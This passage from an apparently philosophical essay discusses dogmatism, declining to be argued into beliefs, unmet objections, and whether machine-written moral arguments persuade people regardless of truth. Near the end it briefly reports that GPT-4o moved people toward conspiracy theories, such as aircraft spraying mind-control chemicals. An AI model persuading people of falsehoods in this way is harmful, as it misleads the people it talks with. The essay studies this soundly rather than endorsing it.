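4. But nobody is entitled to disregard all future evidence against what they believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* reports that most philosophers in the field accepted Harman's solution, which is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. A person who knows something today may no longer know it after hearing the evidence against it, and so may no longer know that this evidence is misleading.

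Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects the first step instead. In his example, Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher told the class. She also realizes that if a reliable friend told her the exam was off, she could not reasonably dismiss the news. So she knows about the exam without knowing that all possible evidence against it is misleading. This is the better solution for moral beliefs, because it lets someone be confident today while admitting that some arguments ought to change her mind.

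Weak evidence is harder to deal with because it may not destroy knowledge. The encyclopedia's example is someone who knows a coin is fair but sees it keep landing heads. Suppose they think there is one chance in a thousand that the coin has two heads, and it lands heads five times in a row. This is 32 times as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, so the chance that the coin has two heads rises to about 3 percent. They can still believe the coin is fair, but it would be dogmatic not to become a little less sure.

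The woman at 95 percent is in a different position when she hears the machine's speech. A run of heads is more likely with a two-headed coin, but the speech is equally likely whichever side is right. She resembles an auditor, another of the encyclopedia's examples, who learns in advance that someone will give him a biased list of facts. He can ignore the list because he has evidence about how its author compiled it, not because he already knows the answer.

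An auditor of this kind has to treat all biased lists alike, including ones that favor his own conclusion, whereas dogmatists discount only the speeches against their own views. The woman is a dogmatist too if she ignores a machine's case for the merchant but becomes more confident because of its case for the Rhodians.

Kripke also imagined a dogmatist who avoids encountering the evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering evidence never gives a worse expected result than not gathering it, if gathering it takes no time, money or other resources. However, reading takes time, and the hundredth machine-written speech on a question is unlikely to contain anything new. A person can decline to read it just to save time, but refusing to read a short list of checked facts is avoiding evidence.

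### Declining to be argued into things

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a stronger refusal in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013. As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's revisionist history of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

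Reading other cranks settled the question for him. Each seemed to have an overwhelming case, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood, for example, can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what archaeology professors believe. He says that if false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it's true, and he should keep his prior belief.

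This is the same calculation as for the machine, applied to one reader's weakness in one field. But Alexander goes further than the calculation supports. He says he will refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a new theory of this kind is right. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a 95 percent belief at 95 percent, so the 5 percent doubt remains.

He applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He thinks many people would be wise to apply it more widely, because anyone who accepts every argument they can't answer is easily misled by clever talkers. He suggests engineers may be overrepresented among terrorists partly because they have never had to learn this caution, though he offers no evidence for this.

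A law student who commented on the essay gave a moral example. In *Buck v. Bell*, the United States Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed a state to sterilize people without their consent. The student found that nearly everyone who supported such laws had good legal and scientific arguments for them. The only dissenter, Justice Pierce Butler, wrote no opinion, so nobody can say whether he had an answer to those arguments or just refused to go along. This is only one case, and the student admits that Butler may have been lucky, but it is a clear example of the danger of following persuasive arguments to a conclusion that should have been alarming.

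Alexander admits that the policy has a drawback. People who never learned to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. The drawback is serious in ethics, where a slave owner in Greece or America who refused to be argued out of his customs would have been following the policy exactly.

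Alexander can also rely on professors of archaeology, whose methods have a record that outsiders can examine. Ethics has experts in its arguments, but they have no record of verdicts that turned out to be right, and they often disagree with one another. According to Fantl, Ballantyne argues that when experts disagree, amateurs seldom have good grounds for trusting one group over another.

### Arguments nobody has made yet

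A listener may have heard only some of the arguments on a question. Sextus argued for suspending judgment because there may be rebuttals nobody has discovered yet, and Ballantyne has developed a modern version of this argument. According to Fantl, Ballantyne thinks it can be a historical accident that nobody has presented a devastating objection to something we believe, since the person who would have thought of it may have died young or gone into another line of work.

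As with Sextus's version, the natural reply is that undiscovered objections and undiscovered defenses cancel out. Ballantyne expected this, according to Rationally Speaking (2012), a philosophy blog that reported on one of his talks. His answer was to consider two sources that would give conflicting information. Suppose one reliable sailor would say that the grain ships had left Alexandria, and another that they had not. Someone who thought about both would be left unsure, because the second sailor doesn't restore the confidence that the first would have taken away.

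How unsure she should be depends on how likely a good objection is. A person's confidence should equal the average of the confidence levels she might have after hearing everything relevant, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a good objection would bring her down to 50 percent, and a 90 percent chance that she would end up certain. The average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95, so if she is 95 percent confident, she has already allowed for the objections she hasn't met. If she thinks the chance of a good objection is 40 percent, her confidence shouldn't exceed 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Ballantyne's argument should therefore lower the confidence of people who haven't made this allowance, and there are probably many of them.

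Button (2008) argues in *Against Pyrrhonian Equipollence* that the possibility of error is not by itself a reason to think a claim false. In his example, a visitor sees a zebra at the zoo, and a stranger says it could be a cleverly painted mule, since there have been such hoaxes. The hoaxes matter because they are evidence about how often such animals turn out to be mules. Similarly, some moral convictions, such as the belief that slavery was just, once had few critics and were later abandoned. This is evidence that some present convictions will also fail, but it does not show which ones.

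Some philosophers conclude that people who know there is evidence they haven't seen are no longer justified in their beliefs. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, points out that these philosophers rely on examples Harman used to support a weaker claim, that such evidence can deprive people of *knowledge*. Under the weaker claim, the woman might have to admit that she doesn't know the merchant did wrong, but she could still be justified in believing it.

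Language models reduce the importance of some objections that a person has not encountered. If a model can write a persuasive objection to a belief 90 percent of the time, whether the belief is true or false, the existence of such an objection is not evidence against the belief. Ballantyne's argument still applies to objections that would survive checking.

### The missing answer key

A listener who keeps her convictions after hearing two equally persuasive opposing speeches may conclude that a speech for a false moral view can be as persuasive as a speech for a true one. That conclusion assumes that some moral views are true.

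Unlike in the factual experiments, researchers have no answer key for moral questions, but they can sometimes tell without one whether the true claim was easier to argue for. If exactly one of two contradictory moral claims is true, and the cases for both persuade 90 percent of listeners, then the true claim had no advantage on that question. If one case persuaded 90 percent and the other 60 percent, researchers would need to know which claim was true to tell whether its truth had helped or hurt.

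But a moral skeptic or relativist may deny that exactly one of the claims is true, and equal persuasiveness does not settle that dispute. Opposing arguments could be equally persuasive if there were no moral truths, but this also happens on questions that do have true answers. GPT-4o, for example, moved people toward and away from conspiracy theories by about the same amount. Equal persuasiveness is therefore poor evidence about whether moral questions have answers.

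Researchers could have a model argue both sides of many moral questions with clear answers. Almost everyone, whether utilitarian or deontologist, agrees that it is wrong to torture a child for amusement or to poison hungry people for profit. If the model persuaded people of the wrong answers about as often as the right ones, anyone who accepts those answers would have strong evidence that its persuasiveness does not track moral truth.

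If the right answers won, the result would be harder to interpret. People resist arguments against their firm beliefs, so the accepted answer would have an advantage even if it were false. For example, arguments for freeing slaves would probably have done badly before an Athenian jury. The researchers could not tell how much of the advantage came from the answers being true and how much from people already accepting them. A result from clear cases also might not extend to hard ones, which may be hard partly because there are good reasons on both sides.

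Some moral disputes depend on facts, and there may be a better answer key for these. Two people who agree that it is just to free an innocent prisoner and unjust to free a murderer may disagree only about whether a certain prisoner is guilty. Researchers who knew the answer could test whether arguments led listeners to the right verdict. This would not work for the daughter and son who disagree about hiding medicine in their mother's soup, because they know the same facts.

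A relativist might say that two equally persuasive speeches contain no error to explain. If what is right for each person is whatever seems right to them, a speech that changes someone's mind also changes what is right for them. But suppose the first speech convinces a listener that the merchant did wrong, and the second convinces her that he did not. Oddly, his act would then be wrong for her after the first speech and innocent after the second, though she learned nothing new about him. Equal persuasiveness doesn't support relativism either. GPT-4o convinced some people that aircraft are spraying mind-control chemicals, but hardly anyone would say that this is true for them.

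People who doubt that there are moral truths can still distrust persuasiveness. A person may care about holding views that she would keep after hearing the other side and learning how a speech affected her. If the speech gives her a view that she would drop under those conditions, it has misled her by her own standards. In the first trolley experiment, many people apparently adopted the view they had read and believed they had always held it. They were mistaken about their own earlier views, whether or not there is a correct answer about the footbridge.
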